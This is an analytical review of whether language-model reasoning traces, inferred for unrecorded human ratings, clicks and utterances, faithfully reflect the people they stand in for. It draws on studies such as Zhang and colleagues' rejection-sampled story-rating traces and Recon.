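# Whether AI-generated reasoning traces can substitute for the human thinking they imitate

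## What a generated reasoning trace is, and what it could stand in for

A reasoning trace is text that a language model writes as step-by-step reasoning, usually before it gives an answer. It often reads like a person working through a problem, and researchers have begun to use it in place of unrecorded human reasons. Many large datasets of human judgements and actions show what each person answered, bought or handed in, but not why. A model can generate an explanation for every entry. An inferred trace is one written to stand for the unrecorded reasoning behind a particular person's answer or action. It is still unsettled how closely inferred traces reflect the people concerned.

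### A score of 2, and a paragraph to go with it

*Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (Chhun, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) introduces HANNA, a collection of 1,056 short stories, most of them machine-written, assembled to study how people judge generated fiction. Three crowd workers scored each story from 1 to 5 on six criteria. For engagement, one of the six, a 2 means that the rater found only one or two things interesting. In one story, a man exhausted from playing games goes home to feed his family. A genie then appears over the ocean, cold sea shatters a window, someone hits the man on the head, a storm arrives and the text stops. The story has an engagement score of 2, with no reason given.

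In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave a model this story and the rating instructions, and kept a trace that ended in the human score. According to the trace, which is a little over two hundred words long, the changes of scene are jarring, the imagery is vivid but incoherent, and a reader might struggle to connect with the protagonist. It ends with a score of 2 because the story "has some interesting elements but is difficult to follow".

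Parts of that paragraph cannot be true of the rater. It opens with what "the user" wants, but the rater had no user. It also discusses at length how "readers" might respond, while the rating form was about the rater's own engagement. The remaining claim is that the confusing plot held the score down to 2 and the odd imagery kept it from falling to 1. That could be true or false of the rater, and nothing in HANNA can show which.

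Even "the rater" is a simplification, because Zhang and colleagues took the median of several workers' scores after setting aside stories on which the workers differed widely. If the median of three scores is 2, at least one worker must have chosen 2, but the others may have chosen 1 or 3, for reasons of their own. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their traces correspond to an aggregated rating, and suggest inferring a separate trace for each annotator in future work.

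### How a model comes to write a trace

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. When a model writes reasoning before its answer, that reasoning becomes part of the text it generates the answer from. A reasoning model is a language model trained to reason in writing before it answers.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the training in unusual detail. The developers began with a template in which the model puts its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The model made 16 attempts at each training question, and a program checked whether the final answer was correct and whether the tags were in place. Training made the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely. The reward did not depend on what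 the reasoning contained. The developers also left out human demonstrations at this stage because they hypothesized that human reasoning patterns might limit the model.

The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, solved hard mathematics problems, but its traces were difficult to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, human annotators rewrote a sample of traces in a natural, conversational style. A language model rewrote more traces in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek-R1 used "I" more often than DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had tended to use "we" or no pronoun. DeepSeek-AI says it did this mainly for user experience, and warns that the style may elicit "unwarranted trust". *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology (2025)*, an independent study of the model, adds that heavy filtering and correction of the training data may account for much of the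 model's human-like manner.

For writing and other tasks without a checkable answer, DeepSeek-R1's developers wanted the model's thinking to start from the user's situation. Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as one of their two main models for generating traces, and the opening of the story trace fits what the developers wanted.

Zhang and colleagues describe model reasoning as intended to align with the thinking of human experts. DeepSeek's account only partly supports this, because one stage of training deliberately avoided human patterns and a later stage imitated a human manner of expression. The conversational tone of a trace is therefore poor evidence that its content is human. The content could still resemble human thinking, since a model trained on large amounts of human writing may well have picked up the considerations that people commonly bring to a story.

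Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to the terms "reasoning trace" and "thinking trace" because both imply that the text resembles the steps a human might take. Their caution is fair, since "trace" is the established word for this kind of text but can mislead when whether the text records anything is the matter under investigation.

### Why the human reasons are missing

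Rating forms usually leave workers little room to give reasons, as the HANNA form shows. Chhun and colleagues expected a worker to spend 90 to 120 seconds on a task and paid $0.28 for it. Each task required six scores, which left 15 to 20 seconds per score, including the time to read the story and a human-written one shown beside it for calibration. The only free-text box was for the name of the first character mentioned, to check that the worker had read the story. Requiring a written explanation for each score would have made the task much longer and more expensive.

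Zhang and colleagues cite the same pressures for annotation in general. Writing out one's reasoning takes far more time than choosing a number, most rating interfaces can't record it, and it is hard to give raters an incentive to do it well. Some projects do collect reasons. *What Makes a Good Story and How Can We Measure It?* (2024), a survey of story evaluation, lists one dataset, StoryER-Scale, that includes reasons for ratings of more than 12,000 stories. It marks another dataset, HANNA, as having none.

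The gap can be even wider outside story rating. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a dataset of 230,965 actions by Amazon shoppers, none of which came with a reason. It also uses OPeRA, a smaller public dataset that includes reasons collected from shoppers, but only 604 for 28,904 actions, or about one for every 48.

### Three objects of comparison

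A trace can be compared with the person's thought process, meaning the mental steps and considerations that actually led to the judgement, whether or not the person can report them. No instrument can measure this process directly. The story rater may have carefully weighed plot against imagery, but with only seconds to decide, they could equally have relied on a quick impression that the story was boring.

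A self-report is what a person says or writes about their own thinking. If the HANNA form had included a box marked "why?", the answers would have been self-reports. Self-reports are evidence about the thought process, not the process itself, and psychologists have long asked how good that evidence is. One kind, the think-aloud protocol, records what a person says while still working on the task, rather than an explanation given afterwards.

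In the story case, there was also a computation inside the model, which produced its own 2. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that reasoning text may set out a valid path to a solution without describing how the model computed its answer. So the trace may not describe this computation, even though the same model produced both.

Much confusion comes from treating these objects as interchangeable. A trace might match a rater's written explanation in every detail while both are wrong about what led to the rater's judgment. A study that compares traces with people's written reasons measures agreement with self-reports. Drawing conclusions about how people think from such a study also requires an argument that the self-reports are accurate. Showing that a trace correctly describes the model's computation doesn't show that it describes human thinking.

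### Plausible and faithful

The standard terms come from research on explaining the outputs of language models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to humans and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They consider it dangerous to conflate the two, and suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

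A trace is plausible if a reader finds it a sensible route to the answer. When it stands in for a person, it can be faithful in two ways. It is faithful to the person if it names the considerations that actually produced the person's judgement, and faithful to the model if it names what actually produced the model's answer. Wang (2026) makes the same distinction in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, noting that a trace may be true to the model's computation and still miss the structure behind the human decision.

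The story case shows how each property can occur alone. Suppose the worker who chose 2 compared the story with the human-written one beside it and marked it down only because it was duller. The generated paragraph about jarring scenes would still be plausible, since a reader would accept it as grounds for a 2, but it would be wrong about the worker. If the model's own score depended on something other than the scene changes, the paragraph would also be wrong about the model.

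Now suppose the worker was rushing through the form, gave 2 for surprise, and repeated that number for engagement on the next line. A trace that happened to give this explanation would be faithful to the worker, but few readers would accept it as a sensible reason for an engagement score. It also couldn't describe how the model reached its score, because the model rated one criterion at a time and had no previous line to copy.

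A trace can be faithful to the model without giving a good reason for the score. If the model's score of 2 depended on the text breaking off mid-sentence, because such texts tended to score badly in its training data, a trace that cited only the break would describe the model correctly. It would still give a poor reason for the score, because HANNA's instructions told workers to disregard such breaks.

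Matching the recorded answer is a weaker property than any of these. Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, asked models to reconstruct how schoolchildren reach wrong answers in arithmetic. In one problem, the correct answer was 10 spoons and the student had written 4. The model set up the right equation, got 10, and then subtracted 6 for no good reason, which gave 4. The trace reaches the student's answer, but a teacher would hardly recognise it as a child's mistake.

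That trace is also a clear instance of rationalisation, an explanation written with the answer already known, which may fit the answer without having produced it. Rationalisations are usually smoother than this one. *Recon* (Zhu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who orders orange juice in a café. "I was feeling thirsty" is consistent with the order but would explain ordering water just as well, while "I like orange juice" accounts for the specific choice. The second explanation seems better, but it would be false if the customer disliked orange juice and ordered it because the coffee machine was broken.

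### What people want the traces for

How closely a trace must match human thinking depends on its use, and prediction requires only a modest match. Developers of simulated users want a model that behaves as customers would, for instance to test a shop's website before real customers see it. Lu and colleagues had a model write a reason for each recorded click, using some real think-aloud shopping sessions as examples, and trained a second model on the results. They state that the synthetic reasoning is "not intended to replicate the actual human thought process". They use it to improve forecasts of the next action, and those forecasts can be tested against the actions of other shoppers. Zhu and colleagues, who also simulate individuals, select traces from which a model can reconstruct what a person did. They note that a successful reconstruction does not establish that the trace recovers the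 person's true reasoning.

More is at stake when traces train or instruct another system. Zhang and colleagues work on automated raters, models that score stories, essays or chatbot replies in place of people. They used inferred traces to train these raters and to write clearer rating instructions. An isolated wrong trace does little damage, but a consistent error could do more. For example, if the generating model attributes every low engagement score to incoherence, raters will be told to look for incoherence even if something else bored the original workers. Zhang and colleagues also propose using the traces to train new human annotators, which would let the traces shape the judgements they are supposed to describe.

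Simulated students raise a similar problem, because a tutor has to respond to the misconception as well as the wrong answer. In *INSIDE the Student's Mind*, Niousha, Kang and Norouzi (2026) gave GPT-5 a student's code from a university programming course, the feedback on it and the student's next submission, and had it write the internal dialogue that might have occurred between the two submissions. They point out that two students may submit identical work for entirely different reasons. A tutoring system developed using the wrong reasons could give fluent help with a difficulty the student never had.

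The most demanding use of a trace is to explain why a person judged as they did, because the trace must then match that person's own reasoning. Teachers need such an explanation when diagnosing a particular pupil, and so do cognitive researchers. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) describes a model that received a higher reward the closer it came to predicting the proportion of people who chose each option in a risky choice. The researchers then examined its traces for what they might imply about human decision-making. Because the reward was for predicting the group's proportions, a high score does not show that anyone in the group reasoned in the way the trace describes. Such a trace may still suggest a hypothesis worth testing on people.

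Wang proposes a ladder of claims similar to these uses: that a model can predict decisions, produce rationales for them, and explain them. Each claim requires its own evidence, and Wang objects that researchers often offer evidence for a lower claim as if it supported the highest. Accurate forecasts show that a model has captured patterns in what people choose, and favourable opinions from readers show that it can write a convincing reason. To show that a model can explain a decision, researchers need evidence that ties its account to whatever produced the decision, and that a model skilled only at writing convincing accounts could not also provide.

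Zhang and colleagues write that whether AI-generated reasoning aligns with human reasoning "remains an open question", especially for subjective tasks, where the reasoning can be highly nuanced. Direct verification is difficult because there are no true human traces to check against. The worker who gave the genie story a 2, for example, has not explained the rating. Zhang and colleagues therefore leave the validity of the traces outside their study and ask whether the traces are useful even if imperfect. Their conclusion nevertheless calls the traces "high-fidelity proxies" for the reasoning of human judges, a description that usefulness alone cannot support.

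## Traces inferred from people's ratings and actions, and what they improve

Researchers who cannot check an inferred trace against a rater's thinking can still test whether the trace is useful. They add traces to a model's training data or instructions, then measure whether the model predicts people's ratings or actions better. Predictions often improve, but the gains are mostly modest, and in several comparisons their cause is unclear.

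### Sampling until the score matches

Zhang and colleagues produce their traces by rejection sampling, which generates many candidates and discards those that fail a test. They give a model an item, such as a story, and the instructions that the human raters used, but not the score that people gave the item. The model writes a trace that ends with its own score. The researchers repeat the request sixteen times, with enough randomness that the attempts differ, and keep the first trace whose score matches the human one.

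The prompt leaves out the human rater's score, so the model cannot write its reasoning to fit that score. The researchers use the score only afterwards, to choose among finished traces. They think a trace that reaches the same score is "more likely (but not guaranteed)" to approximate the rater's thinking.

The difficulty of this test depends on how often the model would reach the label anyway. If each attempt matches with probability p, the probability of at least one match in sixteen attempts is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶. A model that picked scores from 1 to 5 at random would have p = 0.2 and would still match the label at least once for about 97% of items. With p = 0.05 the figure is 56%, and the kept trace then supports a score that the model gives only one time in twenty, so the trace may be unusual even for the model that wrote it.

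Items drop out if sixteen attempts produce no match, so the remaining items lean towards those on which the model and the raters already agree. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may struggle on tasks where the model's judgement differs greatly from people's.

Before generating any traces, they also removed items from HANNA and two other datasets if the raters' scores had a standard deviation above 1. This left 6,934 of 19,950 items in the translation dataset. The results for those datasets therefore provide little evidence about items that people disagree on.

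### Small raters trained on the traces

Zhang and colleagues used the traces to fine-tune, or further train, an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model. They trained a separate copy for each of eight rating tasks drawn from five datasets: the complexity and engagement of HANNA's stories, the overall quality of student essays, the consistency and fluency of news summaries, the quality of Chinese-to-English translations, and the correctness and helpfulness of chatbot replies. Each copy learned to write the kept trace for an item and then the score. Since a trace can be two hundred words long and the score is a single number, most of this training consists of imitating the trace.

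The main measure was Kendall's tau, which is the share of item pairs that the model and the people rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation. Average tau rose from 0.197 to 0.281 with traces from DeepSeek-R1. Ignoring ties, this means the trained model ordered about 64% of pairs as people did, up from about 60%. Traces from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, gave almost the same average, 0.280.

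The table shows tau for each task before training, after training on DeepSeek-R1's traces with the labels, and after training on labels alone.

| Task | Before training | Traces and labels | Labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story complexity | 0.177 | 0.463 | 0.329 |
| Story engagement | 0.275 | 0.048 | 0.166 |
| Student essays | 0.202 | 0.322 | 0.283 |
| News summaries: consistency | 0.141 | 0.276 | 0.193 |
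| News summaries: fluency | 0.275 | 0.319 | 0.167 |
| Translation | 0.171 | 0.260 | 0.217 |
| Chatbot replies: correctness | 0.162 | 0.297 | 0.103 |
| Chatbot replies: helpfulness | 0.176 | 0.264 | 0.072 |
| Average | 0.197 | 0.281 | 0.191 |

With the traces, tau rose on seven of the eight tasks, and five of those rises were statistically significant. On story engagement, it fell from 0.275 to 0.048, which is close to no relation. Other measures for engagement improved. The average squared error fell from 1.939 to 1.364, so the scores came closer to the human ones even though their ranking matched the human ranking less well. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the dataset had too few good examples for engagement. They may be right, because the filter for disagreement could have removed more stories for one criterion than for another. But the complexity scores came from the same pool of stories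 and workers, and complexity shows the largest gain in the table.

Engagement is also the task that depends most on a reader's own reaction. The trace for the genie story discussed what "readers" in general might feel, which may be a poor guide to what held a particular worker's attention. Results from a second base model, built on Meta's Llama, add to the doubt about stories. The model's average tau rose from 0.151 to 0.216, but its tau fell slightly on both story tasks.

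Training on labels alone gave an average of 0.191, slightly below the untrained model. The label-only model improved on four tasks but got worse on story engagement, the fluency of summaries and both chatbot tasks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the traces are essential, but by their description, they trained the label-only model on ratings from all eight tasks together and each trace-trained model on a single task. Learning eight kinds of rating at once may be enough to make a model worse at some of them.

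The label-only model also started out as a reasoning model but learned to give a score without writing any reasoning first, and Zhang and colleagues attribute its poor results to this. If they are right, the comparison shows that a reasoning model rates better when it can reason, but not that its reasoning has to resemble the raters' own.

A more informative control would have used traces chosen without regard to the human label. Both models that generated the traces are much larger than the model trained on them, and a small model can improve by imitating a stronger one, whatever the human raters were thinking. Traces from GPT-4o, an older model that does not reason in writing by default, raised average tau only to 0.237. That could be because its traces were further from the raters' thinking or because it is a weaker model to imitate.

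### Instructions rewritten from the traces

Developers cannot usually retrain the largest commercial models, but they can change the instructions. Zhang and colleagues took ten traces for each score level and had a model condense them into a step-by-step procedure. From another fifty traces per level, they extracted short criticisms, such as that a plot was incoherent. They grouped similar criticisms, picked the most typical of each group, and had a model use these to write new descriptions of each score. Four large models then rated items with the original and the rewritten rating guides. Average tau rose from 0.316 to 0.361 with guides based on DeepSeek-R1's traces and to 0.341 with guides based on gpt-oss-120b's.

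For example, one story had a human score of 2 for complexity. With the original guide, Claude gave it a 1 because it lacked structure, and DeepSeek gave it a 3 because its surreal touches added some complexity. With the rewritten guide, both models began by listing the story's elements and gave it a 2. Claude ended its reasoning with phrases from that guide's description of a 2.

The new description also changed what the score means. The original guide defined a 2 for complexity as "somewhat simple with few elaborate elements". The rewritten one adds that the elements are "underdeveloped, fragmented, or disconnected". Fragmentation sounds more like a lack of coherence, which HANNA's workers scored separately. They may have let incoherence affect their complexity scores too, and the rise in tau on this task from 0.428 to 0.512 is some evidence that they did. But the guide based on gpt-oss-120b's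 traces lowered tau on the same task to 0.401, so the two sets of traces did not reflect what the workers were rewarding equally well.

Similarly, a rewritten guide for engagement tells raters to consider whether "abrupt shifts, confusing elements, or fragmented storytelling" make a story harder to engage with. This turns reasoning close to that in the genie trace into a general rule. Agreement with the human engagement scores rose from 0.303 to 0.380, so the rule has some predictive value. Agreement among the four models fell from 0.883 to 0.810, on a scale where 1 is perfect, although it rose on average across the eight tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the original guide had produced superficial agreement based on a bias the models shared, but they do not test this hypothesis.

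A clearer guide could help even if the traces behind it were wrong about the raters. For engagement, rewriting only the procedure, not the score descriptions, raised tau to 0.372, nearly the full gain. Using far fewer traces, five per level for the procedure and twenty for the descriptions, raised it almost as much, to 0.370. Both results would be expected if much of the benefit came from giving the models any sensible procedure to follow. A guide written by a model that had seen no human scores would have tested this directly.

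### Explanations written with the score in view

Some commercial models show users only a summary of their reasoning, so Zhang and colleagues also tried a method that does not need full traces. They gave a model the item and its human score and asked how someone could arrive at that score, so the resulting traces are rationalisations. They then deleted any mention of the score and used another model to check that the remaining text still led to that score.

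They tested these after-the-fact explanations on three tasks, and only for rewriting instructions. On chatbot correctness, tau was 0.354 with the original guide, 0.370 with a guide based on rejection-sampled traces, and 0.376 with one based on the explanations, though the last also had the largest squared error. In the same order, tau was 0.303, 0.380 and 0.330 on story engagement, and 0.166, 0.188 and 0.172 on the consistency of news summaries. The explanations therefore matched the traces on correctness, but produced about a third of their gain on engagement and a quarter on consistency.

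On the chatbot task, the explanations and the rejection-sampled traces produced equal improvements. The improvement from the explanations is not a sign that they recorded how raters had thought, so the same improvement from the traces is not a sign of it either. The traces did better on the other two tasks, so reasoning written before the score may have some advantage. That advantage might come from a closer match to the raters, but it might equally come from longer or more detailed text.

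Zhang and colleagues claim more in their conclusion than in their abstract. In the abstract, they call models "practical proxies" for unrecorded thinking, which the results support if "practical" means useful for improving automated raters. In the conclusion, they write of "high-fidelity proxies", although they had left the validity of the traces outside the study. No experiment measured fidelity to a human judge, and the after-the-fact explanations show that a text can bring some of the same benefit even when no one claims it has such fidelity.

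### Reasons for a shopper's next click

A rating has only a few possible values, but most of what people do is more open-ended. Lu and colleagues studied online shopping, where a person may type any search term or click any of dozens of links. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the page and the shopper's action and asked for the reason, instead of sampling until an action matched. In their example, a shopper clicks the filter "4 stars and up", and the reason given is that the shopper wants comfortable clothing and is therefore looking for high ratings.

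They then trained smaller models to write a reason and predict the next action. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the action exactly, down to the search term or the product clicked. To measure the effect of the reasons, they trained the same models without them:

| Model and data | Next action, without reasons | Next action, with reasons | Purchase F1, without reasons | Purchase F1, with reasons |
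|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Amazon sessions | 16.67% | 17.26% | 26.92% | 33.86% |
| Mistral-7B, Amazon sessions | 14.17% | 15.84% | 17.99% | 30.12% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Amazon sessions | 9.31% | 15.77% | 4.73% | 33.99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, OPeRA | 32.04% | 35.14% | 71.38% | 75.85% |

The F1 score here measures how well a model predicts whether a shopper ends a session by buying or leaving. It is high only if the model predicts most of the real purchases and few false ones.

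The reasons helped in every row, more with purchases than with individual clicks. For Qwen2.5-7B, however, most of the improvement in predicting clicks came from training on the recorded actions. Without any training on shopping sessions, the model predicted 4.25% of actions correctly. Training on the actions alone raised this to 16.67%, and including the reasons added another 0.59 percentage points.

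Part of the benefit may also come from how Lu and colleagues ran the test. At each step, a model trained with reasons also received the reasons Claude had written for the shopper's earlier actions, while the model trained without them received only the pages and the actions. The comparison therefore combines the effect of training on reasons with the effect of reading a stronger model's interpretation of the session so far. Either could make predictions more accurate even if the reasons didn't match anything the shopper thought.

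The reasons Claude gave are bound to be incomplete in at least one respect, because it worked from a simplified text version of each page, while the shopper saw photographs and a layout. Lu and colleagues point out that the look of a product thumbnail, which is absent from the text, can be central to a decision. If a shopper clicked on a jacket because of its colour in the picture, Claude would probably have cited the price, the rating or the product's description instead.

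Lu and colleagues distinguish accuracy-oriented reasoning, which is good if it leads to better predictions, from cognition-oriented reasoning, which is good if it models how the person actually thought. They describe their own work as accuracy-oriented and say that it suffices for forecasting what a user will do next. For simulated interviews or cognitive modelling, where the reason itself matters, they recommend training on real think-aloud records.

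They are less careful in their introduction, where they present the same results as evidence for modelling "why" people act as well as what they do. They also acknowledge that they have not compared the synthesised reasons with authentic ones. OPeRA contains some authentic reasons, but they used that dataset only to repeat the prediction test.

### Rebuilding what a person said

Zhu and colleagues took on an even more open task, predicting what a particular person would say next in a conversation. Their subjects were two US Supreme Court justices, two British prime ministers, two podcast hosts and two frequent commenters on Reddit. Rejection sampling does not work here, because a model could write thousands of replies without producing the words that Tony Blair used. The common alternative is to show a model the conversation and the real reply and ask for the thoughts that led to it. The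 prompt that Zhu and colleagues used for this tells the model to write as if the reply did not yet exist, so the result reads like reasoning that came before the reply, even though the model had seen the reply when it wrote it.

Their method, Recon, is meant to sort better rationalisations from worse ones. A model writes four candidate traces for a real reply. A second model receives the conversation and one of the traces, but not the reply, and tries to reproduce what the person said. A third model scores each attempt on how closely it matches the real reply in style, intent and values, and Recon keeps the trace that led to the closest match. In the café example, "I like orange juice" would score well because a model that reads it will probably order orange juice, while "I was feeling thirsty" would score badly because it could just as easily lead to water.

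That scoring rewards specific traces, whether or not they are true. If the broken coffee machine was the real reason for the order, a model given only that reason might order tea. The false reason would score higher because it reveals more of the answer. In the extreme case, the highest-scoring trace is a paraphrase of the reply. Zhu and colleagues guard against this by forbidding the trace to quote or allude to the reply and, when they use the score for training, by penalising near-verbatim copies. A trace can still convey the gist. In one of their examples from Prime Minister's Questions, the successful trace includes the prime minister's intention to attack the opposition rather than defend the government, which determines much of the reply.

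To test the selected traces, Zhu and colleagues gave a model eight of a person's past replies, each with its trace, and asked it to reply in a new conversation. The judge compared this reply with one based on unselected traces and chose whichever was closer to what the person really said. Excluding ties, the judge chose the reply based on selected traces in 54.7% of comparisons with Qwen3-8B and 53.5% with GPT-5-mini, compared with 50% expected by chance.

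The size of this advantage depends on the judge. The 54.7% came from the same model that had selected the traces. When Zhu and colleagues used a judge from a different company, the figure fell to 52.1% (95% confidence interval 50.4% to 53.9%), and only the Supreme Court data showed a clear advantage. Two human raters who compared 100 pairs of GPT-5-mini's replies favoured the selected traces more strongly, at 60.7%, but they agreed with each other on only 68% of the pairs.

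Zhu and colleagues also trained models to write traces from which another model could recover the reply, using the reconstruction score as the reward. They tried this only on Prime Minister's Questions. The smallest model reached 70.0%, their highest win rate, while three larger models reached 56.4%, 52.6% and 50.0%.

The result was very different when a model was rewarded only for the accuracy of its reply. This model wrote a trace and a reply from the conversation alone, and its traces won only 38.4% of comparisons, significantly worse than ordinary rationalisations. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning trained only to produce the right action does not necessarily help another model. Some of the traces may also have been at a disadvantage because they led to a different reply from the real one, which was not in the model's prompt. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that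 a trace is informative because the model that wrote it predicts well.

In a control on the Supreme Court data, selection won 61.3% of comparisons when the examples and traces came from the justice being predicted, but 49.0% when the examples came from one justice and the model had to predict the other. If the selected traces were only better written, they should have helped in both cases, so they seem to pick up something particular to the speaker. That could be a habit of questioning or a turn of phrase as easily as a way of thinking, since style is one of the three things the judge scores.

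Zhu and colleagues also ran a test in which GPT-5-mini played the person, so that the original reasoning was available. GPT-5-mini wrote a trace and a reply for each conversation, and Qwen3-8B then tried to predict GPT-5-mini's replies to new conversations. Qwen3-8B did better with GPT-5-mini's own traces than with traces it had inferred from the replies, winning 56.4% of 307 comparisons. Original reasoning can therefore be more useful for prediction than a reconstruction, but a trace that improves prediction need not be close to the original. Zhu and colleagues do not claim otherwise, and they list the method's reliance on rationalisations among its limitations.

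### Simulated users trained on synthesised reasons

Other work builds inferred traces into simulated users, which developers use to train and test chatbots. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed a model real chatbot conversations and Reddit threads, each with the user's actual reply, and had it explain what could have led the user to write that reply. They then trained a simulator to produce such an explanation followed by the reply. Further training rewarded the simulator when a judge model found its replies hard to tell from the user's own.

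After that point, the rewards depended on the reply, so they did not train the reasoning to resemble the user's. The replies became convincing. In a test with human participants, 57% of choices on the chatbot conversations picked the simulated reply as the real user's, and choices on Reddit were evenly split. Wang and colleagues still treat it as an open question whether the simulator's reasoning resembles people's, and propose comparing its traces with thoughts people have spoken aloud.

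In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator from Meta on 2,155 conversations from ThoughtTrace, a dataset in which users report their reasons for sending a message and their reactions to the answers. The training text therefore comes from self-reports instead of a model's guesses.

Phan and colleagues' results do not yet show that human reasons are better than synthetic ones for this purpose. On one benchmark, the original model wrote long reasoning and scored 60.7. After training on users' messages without reasons, it wrote much less and scored 25.7. A version that had also learned from the self-reports wrote at length again and scored 63.0. Much of that recovery could come from having any reasoning at all, since the original model did nearly as well with its own. A comparison with a version trained on synthesised reasons would have helped settle this, but they did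 not report one. They also describe the thoughts the finished simulator writes as model-generated feedback, not observations of a user's internal state.

### What a better prediction leaves untested

A trace that improves predictions for new stories or new conversations must contain useful information, or at least prompt a model to use information it already has. Better predictions may be enough for a developer who wants an automated rater that agrees more often with people. The Supreme Court control also suggests that traces can carry information specific to one person.

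However, usefulness is a poor basis for choosing between competing explanations of the same judgement. Raters trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b were equally good on average, but the guides based on those traces had opposite effects on agreement about story complexity. If two traces gave different reasons for the same worker's score, we could not tell from the near-identical averages of 0.281 and 0.280 which reason, if either, was the worker's.

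Zhang and colleagues suggest that in future annotation projects, a model could generate several traces for the score a rater has just given, and the rater could pick the one closest to their own reasoning. This would take far less effort than writing an explanation. Raters would also need the option to reject all the traces, because otherwise they would have to pick one even if none were right.

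## Why a matching answer does not identify the thinking behind it

A trace can end in the right score and still give the wrong reason, because people can reach the same answer in different ways. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits several explanations equally well. For inferred traces, a short calculation shows how little the recorded answer helps distinguish between those explanations.

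### What the filter keeps

Rejection sampling has an exact description in terms of probability. For an item x and a recorded answer y, the chance that the filter keeps a particular trace is proportional to

P(trace | x) × P(y | trace, x)

The first term is how often the model writes that trace when given the item, and the second is how often it then gives the answer y. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) uses this formula to train models on problems with correct answers, such as school mathematics. Models trained this way outperformed models trained on reasoning written by people, so reasoning can be good training material even if people didn't write it.

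Both terms come from the model, and the rater's only contribution to the formula is y. Suppose that human raters gave a story a 2. The model cites incoherence in 80% of its traces for that story and dull subject matter in the other 20%, and half of the traces citing each reason end in a 2. Out of every 100 traces, the filter accepts 40 that cite incoherence and 10 that cite dullness, so the split is still 80/20. The split would be the same even if the subject had bored 60% of the raters, because the procedure doesn't use that figure.

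Now suppose that traces citing incoherence end in a 2 with probability 0.6, and traces citing dullness do so with probability 0.3. The filter then accepts 48 incoherence traces and 6 dullness traces, or about 89% and 11% of the accepted set.

| Reason | All the model's traces | Kept, if both lead to a 2 equally often | Kept, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3 | Raters' actual reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
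| Incoherence | 80% | 80% | 89% | 40% |
| Dull subject | 20% | 20% | 11% | 60% |

The human label has changed the mix of reasons in the traces only because the model gives a 2 more readily for incoherence than for dullness. In this example, the change moves the traces further from the raters. To match the raters, the model would have to give a 2 six times as often after citing dullness as after citing incoherence.

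Allowing the model more attempts lets researchers find a matching answer for more stories, but it does not change the mix of reasons from which the first match is drawn. If the model never writes a certain reason, such as having copied the score from the line above, filtering will not produce it.

The filter removes some bad candidates, such as traces full of praise for a story that received a 2. The remaining traces would reflect the raters' reasons if the model's two probabilities matched the raters' own. Researchers want to find out whether they match, but relying on the filter requires assuming that they do.

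### People who agree for different reasons

People often give the same answer for different reasons. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which annotators read a text and decide whether a further statement is true, false or impossible to judge from it. The annotators in their two datasets had also explained their answers, and a trained annotator sorted these explanations into eight categories, such as using background knowledge or pointing out that the text doesn't mention something.

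When all four annotators gave the same answer, 76% of pairs of explanations fell into the same category in one dataset and 62% in the other. In the second dataset, the figure was 60% even when the annotators split two against two. Agreement on the answer therefore barely predicted agreement on the reason in that dataset, although each figure comes from fewer than 30 items. The explanations are also self-reports, so they may not capture what produced the answers.

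The annotators also had personal habits in how they explained their answers. In the second dataset, one annotator drew an inference from background knowledge in 54% of explanations and another did so in 16%, although they worked on largely the same items. The item and the answer alone are therefore not enough to determine which annotator's reasoning a model should reproduce.

Psychologists who study choices between gambles have long had the same difficulty inferring how people think from what they choose. *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and colleagues, 2013) compares two accounts. In the first, people weigh each possible payment by its probability and add up the results. In the second, called the priority heuristic, people compare one feature at a time and stop as soon as a difference is large enough. Both accounts explain several well-known patterns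 in people's choices.

Suppose someone must choose between $27 for certain and a gamble that pays $25 with 90% probability and $92 with 10%. Weighing each payment by its probability and adding the results gives the gamble an average value of $31.70, so a person reasoning this way would choose it. A person using the priority heuristic would first compare the smallest payments, $27 and $25, and find the difference too small to matter. They would then compare the chances of receiving the smallest payment, 100% and 90%. That difference is just large enough to decide the choice, and it also favours the gamble. A trace describing either process would pass a filter that checks only the choice.

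Pachur and colleagues therefore hid the payments and probabilities behind boxes on a screen and recorded which ones people opened. In their first experiment, the order in which people opened the boxes fitted the heuristic better, but how often they opened each box fitted neither account. In the second, people seemed to rely more on the heuristic when a choice was difficult and more on weighing and adding when it was easy. *Toward Well-Posed Problems in the Social Sciences* (2026) points out that response times can serve a similar purpose.

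Even within a single theory, a person's choices can fit many different explanations of how they decided. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) reports one person whose choices were compatible with nearly 351,000 different settings of the same model.

### Unusual judgements and pooled scores

The judgements that the filter discards are often those that most need explaining. A label that the model reaches 5% of the time takes 20 attempts on average to match, so 16 are often too few. If the model reached the human score 40% of the time on 900 stories and 5% of the time on another 100, 16 attempts per story would match practically all of the 900 but only about 56 of the 100. Unusual judgements would fall from 10% of all the stories to about 6% of those kept.

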